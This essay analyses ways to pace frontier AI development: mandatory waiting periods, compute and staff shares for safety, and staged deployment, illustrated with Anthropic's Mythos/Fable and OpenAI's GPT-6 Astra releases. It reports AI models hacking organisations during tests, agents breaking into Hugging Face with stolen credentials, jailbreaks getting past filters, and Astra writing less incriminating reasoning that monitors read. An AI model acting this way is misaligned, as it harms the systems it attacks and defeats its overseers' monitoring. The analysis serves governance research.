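Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has delayed anything. They would need to have seen the original schedule to know that Anthropic really postponed pre-training from November to January. A company whose chips arrived late could claim that it delayed out of caution. Outsiders checking the 14-day rule would need to know when training ended and what staff did with the model in the next two weeks.

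Under annawang's proposal, a developer would file a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days, nobody at the company could then use that version of the model for anything except safety testing. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The rule would apply to any family of models with a version substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

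The hash would let the auditor check that the model in use is the one the developer registered, without the developer handing over the weights. It would not prove that staff left the model alone during the wait. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the rule would have to specify how much further training restarts the waiting period. annawang would let training continue during the wait, partly because a ban would encourage developers to set aside fewer versions for testing.

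Someone inside the company could check how staff use the model. Anthropic has brought in outside specialists from METR, SecureBio and Accenture to work within the company as *embedded evaluators*, and promised them access like that of its employees. thezvi argues that companies have not fully delivered this, since they have trade secrets to protect and wide access is expensive and inconvenient. Evaluators could still verify a waiting period with much less than full access. They would mainly need the date training ended and reliable records of who used the model and for what, though they would have to trust that those records were complete.

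### What competitors do in the meantime

Anthropic's first long delay came in the summer of 2022, when it finished training the original Claude and Amodei held it back for more safety tests, partly to avoid setting off an industry race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

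The same could happen again. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that made them all wait would remove much of a careful company's disadvantage, which is a good reason to prefer it to voluntary delays. But it would not bind developers in China, whose models Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind.

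ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that the United States would lose less of this lead through delays than people expect. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. They can also wait for training data to become cheaper, or copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so faces less wind.

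The size of this benefit is uncertain, but ChinaTalk draws on estimates from two research organisations. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. IFP estimates that the leading American companies have 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP also estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those 13 months, which would explain nearly all of the difference between the expected lead and the observed one. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

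This argument works best for delays in *release*, such as Anthropic's wait for better classifiers. During such a delay, the American company keeps improving its models privately while its followers have less to copy. A delay in pre-training or a ban on using new models for research also slows the leader, and ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to take away much of the lead, though probably not all of it. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so most of the lead would remain even if the delay did not slow Chinese developers at all.

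Better protection against copying would weaken the argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that holds up, Chinese developers already learn much less from released models, so a delay would deprive them of less. But the company expects attackers to find ways round the defences, and users of a model that writes software can still see the code it produces and many of the steps it takes.

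None of this helps against Google or OpenAI, which can build leading models without copying Anthropic's. A release delay also doesn't protect anyone from a model that misbehaves inside the company. If the developer keeps training while it waits, the gap widens between what it uses internally and what outsiders can examine.

### Dates and conditions

A fixed waiting period guarantees time to look for faults, but its length doesn't show whether the model is safe, because fourteen days can pass without anyone running a useful test. Anthropic's pause in general release avoids this problem because it ends only when the classifiers are good enough. But Anthropic both sets that standard and judges whether it has been met, and each week without a new product gives the company another reason to decide that it has. A fixed wait is easier for outsiders to verify, since anyone who knows the start date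 can check whether 60 days have passed.

A developer can combine a minimum time with a condition that must be met before the delay ends. Anthropic's pre-training delay, for example, lasts at least six weeks and continues if the company is dissatisfied in January. Amodei's proposed law would do something similar by letting an agency extend the 60 to 90 days. Failing to meet the condition must have consequences, though. thezvi observes that the major companies already test their models before release and doubts that those tests have "any teeth". The delay is wasted if a developer finds a serious fault on day 50 and goes ahead anyway on day 61.

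Giving an agency the power to extend a delay creates another risk. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could shut it off. He also fears that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. These objections apply more to open-ended extensions than to the fixed wait, which leaves officials little to decide. A law could limit this risk by requiring the agency to name the unresolved fault behind each extension and set a date for reconsidering it. It could spare newcomers by covering only the most capable models, as annawang's proposal does.

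Any fixed number of days would also need regular revision. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a company goes from a new model every six months to one every three, a 60-day wait grows from a third of the time between models to two-thirds. If it goes to one every six weeks, it will have a new model before the previous one has finished its wait. Developers would then press for shorter waits just as their models became capable of long tasks and group behaviour, where faults take longest to find.

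## Fixed shares of computing power and staff

Besides delaying a model, a developer can reserve a fixed share of its computing power and staff for safety work. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power, a group of scientists asked for a third of research budgets, and two forecasters want to cap the computing power used to make models more capable at 15%. These figures are hard to compare because each is a share of something different.

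### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. It named no outside auditor and did not explain how it would count the 20%.

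The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so it was much smaller than it sounds. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the year it makes such a pledge, and its supply triples every year. Over four years it has 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. If the team gets a fifth of the original supply in each of the four years, it receives 80 units, or 2% of the total. If the team gets that fifth only once, spread across the four years, it receives 20 units, or 0.5%.

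Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% and repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the last year. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement supports the report of a shortage, but he gave no percentage. OpenAI broke up the team after he and Sutskever left.

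In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. If that means 20% of all the company's computing power, the amount is far larger, but many more kinds of work count towards it. OpenAI's monitoring now uses about a fifth as much computation as the activity it monitors. A company that used half its computing power to run models, and monitored all of that activity at the same rate, would use another 10% on monitoring and so meet half of a 20% pledge without doing any safety research. OpenAI does not appear to have published accounts that would let an outsider check either version of the commitment.

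### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, May 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a larger share. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This share of the budget would cover salaries as well as computers. The proposed work included supervising models that outperform their supervisors, understanding how models work internally, and testing for dangerous abilities.

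Bengio and colleagues argued for a third because safety was neglected, with only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications concerning it, and because spending on safety should be comparable to spending on capabilities. The second reason explains the rough size of the figure but not why it should be a third. If a company spends a third of its budget on safety and the rest on capabilities, capabilities still get twice as much. The two are equal only if another third goes to something else, such as product design. They also did not estimate how much risk spending a third would remove, or how much more risk would remain if companies spent a quarter.

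No major developer is known to have adopted the figure, and the proposal did not assign anyone to check compliance. An auditor would have needed access to private budgets and a rule for deciding which projects count as safety work.

### Logging, disclosure and a 15% cap

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project propose limiting capabilities work instead of setting a minimum for safety work. They also describe how a company could prove that it had kept to the limit.

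The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records the owner, the code and data, and which type of chip the job used and when. It also records whether an AI agent started the job and which other jobs and agents the job launched, so that an auditor can trace work that no person directly ordered. The company keeps transcripts of customers' use unless it has agreed not to.

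Staff then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, because new chips do much more work per hour than old ones. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. A job counts as capabilities work if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. Staff also estimate how much computing power is idle, such as spare chips and new racks that nobody has switched on.

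The company publishes the resulting breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as something other than capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be selected. If a wrongly classed project takes up 10% of that category, the sample has about a 96% chance of including it. If the project takes up 1%, the chance is only 26%. Even when the sample includes the project, a reader still has to recognise the mistake from the description.

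Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or to a regulation with serious penalties. That framework may be a weak place to start. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy, and worries that any major developer could game such documents.

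Larsen and Dean's blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) illustrates the idea with two invented allocations.

| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers, apart from use that feeds into training | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
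| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example the cap frees 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and seven to research on topics other than capabilities. The proposal therefore mainly slows development and only secondarily reserves resources for safety. Customers pay for the computing power they use, so a cap should cost a company much less than switching its chips off.

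### How long a cap would delay AI

The example uses a 20% cap, but Larsen and Dean base their main estimate on a 15% cap. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (recursive self-improvement that gets faster and faster) by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

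A simple calculation gives a similar delay. If a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 15%, that research gets 4.4 times less. But the company's total supply keeps growing. In the version of the AI Futures model that ronbodkin described, it grows 2.8 times a year. The time t in years before growth cancels the cut is then:

2.8^t = 4.4, so t = ln(4.4) / ln(2.8) ≈ 1.4

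After about 17 months, the company would spend as much computing power on capabilities as it did before the cap. From then on, the computing power for this research would stay 17 months behind where it would have been without the cap. Model capabilities would probably be delayed by less, because researchers would use the scarce computing power more carefully and keep having ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar argument about American companies as a whole: each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a company that gives up a large share loses less ground than one might expect.

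A cap set at a fixed percentage therefore allows more capabilities research in absolute terms every year. To keep that research at its January 2027 level, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 15% to about 5% within a year.

The cap covers experiments as well as large training runs because of what Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls "software overhang". If a company postpones its training runs while its researchers keep finding better methods, the unused improvements pile up. The next training run could then produce a sudden jump in ability, and somebody could steal the methods in the meantime. Anthropic's delay of its pre-training carries this risk to the extent that its capabilities research continues, although the company has reassigned some of the people who would do it.

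### Checking where the computing power went

A company can cheat on a cap by misleading auditors about what its known chips are doing or by using chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland argues that companies could evade almost any limit on AI development in the same two ways, including a waiting period before a new model may help with research. To confirm that nobody used the model during that period, an auditor has to know about every computer that could have run it.

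Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about two loopholes that don't require an outright lie. Staff might run capabilities work on computers outside the company's own accounts or classify it as something else. Dean and Larsen would make companies state that they do neither. Executives could still lie, and employees could conspire without their knowledge. But a chief executive who is liable for a false disclosure has a good reason to look for such schemes.

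Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their audit would not withstand serious attempts to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. At the growth rate above, the extra computing power amounts to about four months of progress, a third of the delay the cap is supposed to bring. The 6% is also a forecast about a system that companies have not yet built.

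Counting chips is easier than establishing what they are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several ways to measure computing power, such as operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and notes that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for policing a treaty between countries are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. An audit inside one country is less demanding, because auditors can question employees and courts can punish false statements.

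A more thorough audit also reveals more secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* makes this point about agreements between the United States and China, but it holds for companies too. The logs that Dean and Larsen want would show an auditor what each research team is trying and which data it uses, which is much of what a competitor would want to know. For this reason, companies have already held back some of the access they promised to embedded evaluators.

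### Staff moved to safety work

Anthropic has disclosed headcounts instead of a percentage. It first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company announced in November 2026 that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* adds that these are also technical employees.

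A transfer like this reduces risk both by adding people to safety work and by taking them from the teams that make models more capable. Its relative size is hard to judge without knowing how many technical staff Anthropic has. A hundred people would be 10% of a staff of 1,000 but 2% of a staff of 5,000. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public about them, a claim that is even harder to check than a headcount.

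Some of the new work also serves the business. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to align its models better. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, this would count as capabilities work if it made the models even slightly more capable. Anthropic also plans to move more research into secure computing systems to protect its algorithmic secrets. Tight security makes it harder for a criminal to steal a dangerous model and also keeps valuable methods from competitors.

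### What safeguards cost to run

Developers have published a few measurements of how much computing power their safeguards use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described filters that Anthropic built to stop users from getting help with weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that added about 1% and refused fewer harmless requests. The successor first screens every conversation with a check that uses very little computation and is based on the model's internal activity. It passes only the suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more computation.

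OpenAI's more recent estimate of roughly 20% is for monitors that look for misbehaviour by agents that may work for hours and use many tools, whereas Anthropic's filters look for a narrow set of dangerous subjects. All three figures are shares of the computation spent on running models, so they would be smaller as shares of a company's total computing power. If a fifth of that total goes to serving customers, a filter that adds 1% to the computation for serving them uses 0.2% of the total.

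A safeguard that uses little computation is not necessarily good enough. Ten months after Anthropic described filters that needed less computation, it paused general release of new models because its classifiers were not good enough. The next version of the classifiers may well need more computation.

### Inputs and risk

Anthropic's filters show what can go wrong with a fixed share. Suppose a regulator in 2025 had required companies to use 20% of their inference computation on safeguards. Anthropic's first filters would have met the requirement. Their successor would have fallen far short of it, even though it did much the same job with a fraction of the computation. To comply, Anthropic would have had to use the computation it saved on more safeguards, which might have been useful, or run the old filters for no benefit. An inspector who checked only the percentage could not tell which it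 had done.

Companies can also choose what counts as safety work. Researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. The technique also helped to turn language models into popular chatbots. A company with a minimum safety budget would list such work under safety, while one with a cap on capabilities would say that the work does not affect capabilities.

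Dean and Larsen deal with this by counting all mixed work as capabilities work. That removes the most tempting excuse, but research that makes a model both safer and more useful then has to compete for the same 15% as research that only makes it more powerful. Companies would probably do less of the mixed research, although it is the safety research they have most reason to fund.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested another solution in August, which was for companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. If both are shares of the same total, at most 5% is left for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety. A company is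 unlikely to pass off valuable capabilities research as safety research if its competitors can read the results. The exceptions are the weak point, because some safety research, such as a study of how to get round a filter against biological weapons, is dangerous to publish, and a company could use the same excuse to keep other work private.

A fixed share also doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A company whose best model poses little danger would face the same 15% cap as one whose model can hack into power stations. IFP proposes that companies move computing power and staff away from automated AI research only once that research passes a threshold for severe risk. Lifland and colleagues would adjust their minimum shares as models become more capable, using a measure such as Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

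These alternatives bring back the problem that made a reserve necessary. If testers fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, the model will appear to be below the threshold and the company will not move any computing power or staff. A fixed share has an advantage against unverified risk because it applies whether or not the tests have found a danger. An auditor can also check a fixed share to within some margin of error, whereas nobody can yet audit a claim that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe.

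Lifland and colleagues still regard compute shares as "imperfect proxies". Ideally, they would have outside assessors hold each company to a maximum level of risk, and they give 1% existential risk per month as an example (about 11% over a year). They admit that such assessments are subjective, and so more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. For now, compute shares seem preferable because they can be checked, provided that nobody treats compliance as proof of safety. It would make sense to combine a modest share that always applies with a larger one that takes effect when tests find something worrying.

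Being able to check a percentage does not help anyone choose it. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspections.

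## Staged deployment

A developer can also hold some access in reserve. In a *staged deployment*, it releases a model to a small group or with narrow permissions, watches what happens, and then widens or withdraws access. For example, it might let 1,000 businesses use an agent that can read their accounts before it lets a million use it or lets the agent make payments. The EU's code of practice lists staged access among the safeguards a provider may use.

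Unlike a delay, a small release provides evidence from real users. The developer then has to decide how much larger each stage should be.

### How fast to widen access

A clean record over n uses puts the 95% upper limit on the incident rate at about 3/n, just as it does for clean tests. If the next stage involves k times as many uses, the number of incidents it could produce at that limit is:

(3/n) × kn = 3k

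If the first stage has no incidents and use then doubles, the next stage could bring up to about 6 incidents. If use grows tenfold, it could bring up to about 30. These figures are the same whether the first stage had a thousand uses or a billion. They are averages for the worst rate that the clean record leaves plausible, so the actual count could be somewhat higher by chance.

Smaller steps are safer but take longer. The table shows how long a developer would need to get from 1,000 users to 100 million if each stage lasted two weeks and everyone used the model equally often.

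| Growth at each step | Possible incidents in the next stage | Steps needed | Time until full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 | 17 | 34 weeks |
| 4× | 12 | 9 | 18 weeks |
| 10× | 30 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| 100× | 300 | 3 | 6 weeks |

A developer that keeps the same model and safeguards can combine the evidence from its incident-free stages. After stages of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 users, it has evidence from 7,000 users. The upper limit for a stage of 8,000 is then about 3.4 incidents (3 × 8,000 ÷ 7,000), instead of the 6 calculated from the last stage alone. With tenfold steps, combining stages only lowers the limit from 30 to about 27.

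The rule can also be used to limit the size of the next stage. If a developer can tolerate B incidents in that stage, it should multiply use by no more than B/3. For example, thirty wrongly deleted files might be acceptable, which would allow a tenfold increase. But if even one incident would be intolerable, the next stage would have to be less than a third of the size of the last one. Incident-free use alone can never justify widening access in that case, so the developer needs other evidence that the model is safe.

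All this assumes that somebody notices every incident. If a developer notices only one in five, the limit is five times as high, and doubling use could bring 30 incidents instead of 6. Developers do miss incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026, including Anthropic's announcement in July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, which its staff established by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Outsiders may have to wait even longer. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

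Like the limit for clean tests, the rule also depends on the assumptions that incidents occur independently and that the next stage involves the same kinds of use as the last. A jailbreak posted on a forum would violate the first assumption.

Staging makes the second assumption especially doubtful, because developers usually admit their most trusted customers first. A month without incidents among banks' security teams is some evidence that the model doesn't misbehave by itself, but almost none about how an extortionist would use it.

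### GPT-2

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published the smallest of four versions first and the larger ones in May, August and November. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could stop widening access but could not withdraw it. Each stage also involved a more capable model, so a stage without problems was weaker evidence about the next one than the 3k rule assumes. OpenAI also lost control of the timing when two graduate students published their own reproduction of the largest version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

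### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a much more restricted release. The company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, and wanted better safeguards against its most dangerous answers before offering similar models to everyone.

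It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Access then changed several times:

| From (2026) | Who could use the hacking abilities | Who could use the rest of the model |
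|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | The same organisations |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met security requirements | The same organisations |
| 9 June | Existing partners, through Mythos 5 | Everyone, through Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody, in the case of Mythos 5 | Nobody, in the case of Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Some American organisations | Nobody outside that group |
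| 1 July | Partners approved by the US government | Everyone |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | Everyone |

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, again under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

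The main lesson was that people could not repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in how few flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Outsiders can't check most of the results. But describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and software companies conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. The low patch count also covers only open-source projects. Partners could repair their own code faster, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

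These results concern the safety of other people's software. They are little help in judging whether it was safe to give more people the model, because Anthropic did not report how often partners misused it or it acted outside its instructions. Anthropic nevertheless extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Financial Times named Samsung, the payments network Swift and NATO among them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*.

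Going from 50 organisations to 200 makes k equal to 4. Even if there had been no incidents in the first eight weeks, there could have been up to 12 in the next eight. An incident might be a criminal using a stolen password to access the model.

### One model with two sets of permissions

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it launched Fable 5 for everyone and described its safeguards as "now robust enough". The safeguards may have passed their last tests that week. The evidence Anthropic offered came from people deliberately attacking them. Outside researchers who were offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, had made progress towards one in a brief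 test.

Anthropic was right to use this kind of evidence. Expanding a release from 200 vetted organisations to hundreds of millions of people makes k very large and gives criminals access for the first time.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When filters in Fable detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead. For Glasswing partners, Mythos lifts the filters on hacking. The public therefore gets most of the model's abilities at once, and Anthropic holds back the dangerous ones. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, so that staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests. (Anthropic limited subscribers' use of Fable in stages as well, but only because it was short of computing capacity.)

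The filters are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters will mostly produce harmless answers. The blocking inconvenienced ordinary users, although the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic had to withdraw both models three days after the launch. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued an order on 12 June forbidding access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable to identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws.

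Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more routine programming. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after the public had been without Fable for 19 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirmed the change.

A developer can evidently withdraw a model within hours if the model runs on computers the developer controls. But the developer can't withdraw access from one group without knowing who belongs to that group. Partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair software also lost access because of the order. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not cause a recall, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

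The dispute would have been easier to settle if the company and the government had agreed beforehand on what kind of incident should lead to withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how hard they are to discover. Such a rating could also determine when access widens, for instance under a rule that no new stage begins while a severe jailbreak remains unfixed.

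Anthropic kept the split for later versions. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes separate programmes through which security professionals and life scientists can apply for looser filters. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 would run inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code, so business customers can benefit from its findings without having free use of it. Mythos 5.2 is still open only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

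### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after it classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity. In expert tests, OpenAI had seen Astra break out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer after the browser merely opened a file.

OpenAI limited both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could do with it. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners got the full hacking abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend those abilities next through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers would get the rest of the model on the first day and other paying customers would get it later. People on the free and cheapest plans would not get access.

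OpenAI can also restrict a suspicious customer without cutting off everyone else, because Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considers risky. Automated monitors run whenever the model uses tools. If they detect signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, they can stop the task or make the user review it before it continues.

Before the release, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its own staff's programming work and found that Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but employees' programming tasks are a narrow sample of what outside users will ask for. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. A deployment stage without warnings is therefore weaker evidence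 of safety for Astra than for a model whose reasoning reveals its misbehaviour.

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI did not say how long the first stage would last or what result would end it. It expected the safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged at the launch that nobody can be certain how a new model will behave after release.

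That uncertainty is a good reason to stage a release, but outsiders can't tell how much the first stage reduced it. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many incidents occurred among Astra's first testers or how much those testers used it. With those two figures, anyone could estimate the risk of the next step.

### Who gets access first

A developer that limits access has to choose who gets it, and that choice can make some companies richer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not said when it would open a formal application programme. The first partners included the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, so a smaller competitor without the model had to compete against them with weaker tools.

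The developers also have a financial interest. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. The same company then decides that an ability is too dangerous for general release and sells it to selected customers.

The developers answer that early access gives defenders time. Anthropic said it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who uses Windows is safer, including people who never get access to Mythos. Anthropic estimated that major attacks on most of the 150 organisations it added in June could each affect more than 100 million people.

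Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI released Astra three months later, although with its hacking abilities restricted, so the head start may be shorter than Anthropic thought.

Defenders benefit only if they use the time to fix flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects and was preparing to report another 827. It knew of 75 patches. Even if maintainers had made all of them in the 45 days since Glasswing began, fixing the remaining 1,282 flaws at that pace would take more than two years. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, and it had probably missed some unannounced patches. Still, a joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

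Fable 5 came out 63 days after Glasswing began, before the usual 90 days for repairs had passed, so the public depended more on Fable's filters than on finished repairs. The case for early access is therefore strong for companies that can fix their own code quickly, but weaker for volunteer maintainers who receive more reports than they can handle. Money may help these volunteers more than access to the model would. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security in April and announced a $35 million fund in August.

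A developer could publish its criteria for who gets a head start and let anyone apply, as Anthropic now does in part with its three tiers, instead of choosing privately. An independent body could also make the choice. Anthropic has suggested that such a body might be best suited to host large security projects of this kind.

### Where staging fails

Staged deployment requires that the developer be able to stop a release, and it loses that ability when it publishes a model's weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 so that it could run more safety tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained that the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. Before the release in August, staff trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these did not reach OpenAI's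 threshold for High capability.

A developer could first offer such a model on its own computers, then publish the weights if no safety problems appeared. But the hosted stage would not include every kind of use that follows release, because people who download the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, which users of the hosted version can't do.

A small stage can also easily miss a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe once in every 100 million uses on average. A first stage of one million uses would have a 99% chance of seeing none, but a full release of a billion uses would cause ten on average. The 3k rule does account for this risk, since it allows for the possibility of up to 3,000 incidents after a thousandfold increase in use. However, a developer that followed the rule strictly would never widen access, because even one catastrophe is too many.

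Staged release does not protect against harm that occurs before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The break-in did not involve customer access. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented it, so its testers had less protection than the public. Testers often need to switch safeguards off to elicit a model's full ability, which makes the test itself risky.

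A developer can use the same method inside the company. After pausing some training that summer, OpenAI first resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. But small runs without incidents are only weak evidence that a large one will be safe. If the large run involves a hundred times as much activity, it could still produce up to 300 incidents, and the stronger model it produces may cause kinds of incident that the small runs could not.

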